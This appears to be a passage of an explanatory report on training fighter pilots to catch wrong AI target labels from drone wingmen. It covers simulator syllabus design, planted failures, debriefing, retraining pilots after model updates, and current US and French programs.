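The aircrew started at about chance level. Someone who guessed, accepted every proposal or rejected every proposal would be wrong about 50% of the time, so the first flight doesn't show whether they were inclined to trust the drones. Someone who worked out half the proposals correctly and guessed the rest would be wrong 25% of the time. Reaching that level after 45 minutes of practice is a large improvement, but a 25% error rate is still far too high for approving a strike.

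The experiment shows that aircrew can learn to check proposals better, which is different from learning how far to trust the drones. A computer program generated the statements, and the experimenters fixed the share of wrong ones at half. The aircrew therefore had no AI whose strengths and weaknesses they could learn. The two kinds of training affect different parts of the same result:

share of wrong proposals caught = share checked × share of errors caught when checked

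Suppose a trained pilot catches 75% of errors when checking the AI's proposals, but checks only 40% of them because the AI is usually right. The pilot then catches 30% of the wrong proposals. Experiencing the AI's failures might lead the pilot to check 80% of proposals, and so catch 60% of the wrong ones.

Skill at checking can even do harm if pilots trust their own judgment too much. If the drone is right 95% of the time and the pilot 75%, a pilot who overruled the drone whenever they disagreed would raise the error rate from 5% to 25%. A pilot who is less accurate than the drone should treat a disagreement as a reason to look again or ask for more information. A drill in which half the proposals are wrong could instead teach pilots to overrule the drone whenever they disagree with it.

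### What a simulator syllabus needs

Instructors could choose failures for the syllabus from the model's test record. These failures would include a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder labelled "hostile", an enemy labelled "friendly", a contact the AI never marks, an unfamiliar radar that it confidently identifies as a known one, and labels that stay on the screen after a data source has failed. Instructors should vary the details, since Patriot crews who had trained on past incidents still had trouble when events differed from what they had practised.

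When a training scenario gives the pilot a wrong AI label, the cockpit should sometimes contain evidence against it, so that a careful pilot can catch the error. Other scenarios should offer no such evidence, because pilots also need to learn when checking can't settle the question and the rules require them to hold fire. The syllabus also needs correct labels that look doubtful, so that pilots can't pass by rejecting anything odd.

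Choosing how often the AI fails is harder. Suppose each pilot should meet four kinds of failure three times each, for a total of 12 wrong labels. At a realistic error rate of 5%, that takes 240 labels, or 20 simulator missions with 12 contacts each. Raising the error rate to 25% would cut this to four missions, but pilots would be practising with a much worse AI than the real one. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites evidence that people may do worse with an aid than without one if its reliability falls below about 70 to 75%. Pilots might therefore sensibly learn to ignore the AI in the simulator, but they would carry that habit into the aircraft, where the AI is more reliable.

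One solution is to train the two skills separately. Short drills like Hurault's could include many wrong identifications, provided the instructor presented them as exercises and not as output from the squadron's AI. In full missions, the AI would fail about as rarely as it does in tests. These missions would not need many failures, since one early failure was enough to change how Reichenbach's students checked. Some missions should contain no failures and others two, so that pilots don't learn to relax after catching the first.

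Debriefing has to reveal every failure. A pilot who never finds out that a label was wrong will count it as another success for the AI, so the planted failure will increase complacency. The instructor should give as much attention to a wrong label that the pilot caught as to one that led to a shot at a friendly aircraft.

An instructor could borrow a method from Reichenbach and colleagues, who stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis and asked what information the student had looked at. The instructor could then compare the pilot's answers with a recording of the display to tell whether the pilot didn't look at the information that contradicted the AI, looked without taking it in, or saw the contradiction and discounted it, since each calls for different coaching.

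The squadron would also have to check that pilots were not following fewer wrong labels simply because they had started rejecting more right ones.

### Retraining pilots after a model update

A pilot's knowledge of an AI's failures can go out of date when engineers update the model, even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions are each wrong on 50 of the same 1,000 recorded contacts but share only 20 errors. Both are 95% accurate, but 30 of the 50 errors a pilot could have learned are gone, and 30 new ones have replaced them.

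Pilots may not quickly notice on their own that a new version of a model has changed in reliability. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025), an aid's initial reliability affected how much participants trusted it, but their trust did not follow later changes in reliability, even with immediate feedback. A pilot might similarly carry over trust from the old version of a model to the new one.

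Engineers could run the old and new versions on the same recordings before release and give instructors a list of the new errors. A short simulator session built from that list would show pilots the new weaknesses much sooner than ordinary flying would. A briefing might be enough if few labels changed, but pilots should experience any new kind of failure before relying on the new version in combat.

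Weekly updates like Centaur's would leave time to train pilots on the new version's failures, but retraining a model between two sorties, as in Project Overwatch, would not. For the second sortie, the display could mark labels that depend on newly learned signals, and commanders could require other evidence before a pilot fires on a target with a marked label. Commanders could instead keep the old version for decisions to shoot until pilots have trained on the new one, but pilots would then lose the benefit of the update against a radar that the enemy had just changed.

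### What air forces do now

Air forces are already giving pilots practice with AI-equipped drones. An F-22 pilot has commanded a drone wingman in simulated combat (Tom's Hardware, *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*). The same type of drone had flown alongside F-35s by September 2026, though its maker was still working to demonstrate true teaming (Newdick (2026), *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). France plans to fly crewed fighters with AI-powered combat drones in 2028 (Ruitenberg (2026), *French Air Force plans loyal wingman flight in 2028*).

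These accounts leave open whether pilots practice responding to wrong AI recommendations, and air forces may keep such training secret. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers who tested the West Point cadets, told Defense One that the cadets' AI education is probably not representative of the US military (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*).

The equipment for failure training is becoming available. In September 2026, the US Air Force's training command linked a T-7A training jet in flight with its ground-based training system for the first time (Singsit, 2026, *AETC links T-7A aircraft and simulators in first live-virtual flight test*). With a link like this, an instructor could send a wrong label for a simulated contact to a pilot in flight. The pilot would have to check the label under physical strain that a ground simulator can't reproduce,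 and the instructor would know the contact's true identity.

Researchers from Thales, the French air force academy's research centre and the US Air Force Research Laboratory have built a simulator that could serve the same purpose on the ground. In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026), participants flew a simulated Rafale on a strike mission without assistance, with a conventional autopilot, or with an AI that recommended taking over the steering. They could accept or reject its recommendations. They missed 33% of their strikes without assistance, 12.5% with the autopilot and 8.3% with the AI.

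Practice may explain part of that improvement, because the flights with the AI were listed last in each of the two rounds. The comparison is also between different amounts of help, and it doesn't separate participants' responses to right and wrong recommendations. Adding deliberate errors to the AI's recommendations would make the simulator a test of training on AI failures.

Such a test would need to run for months. Hurault's aircrew repeated their flight after one day, and Reichenbach's students encountered the first and last wrong diagnoses in the same session. A fighter pilot may go much longer between a simulator lesson and an engagement. Squadrons could plant a wrong label in routine simulator sessions one, three and six months after the training to find out how soon pilots need to repeat the training.
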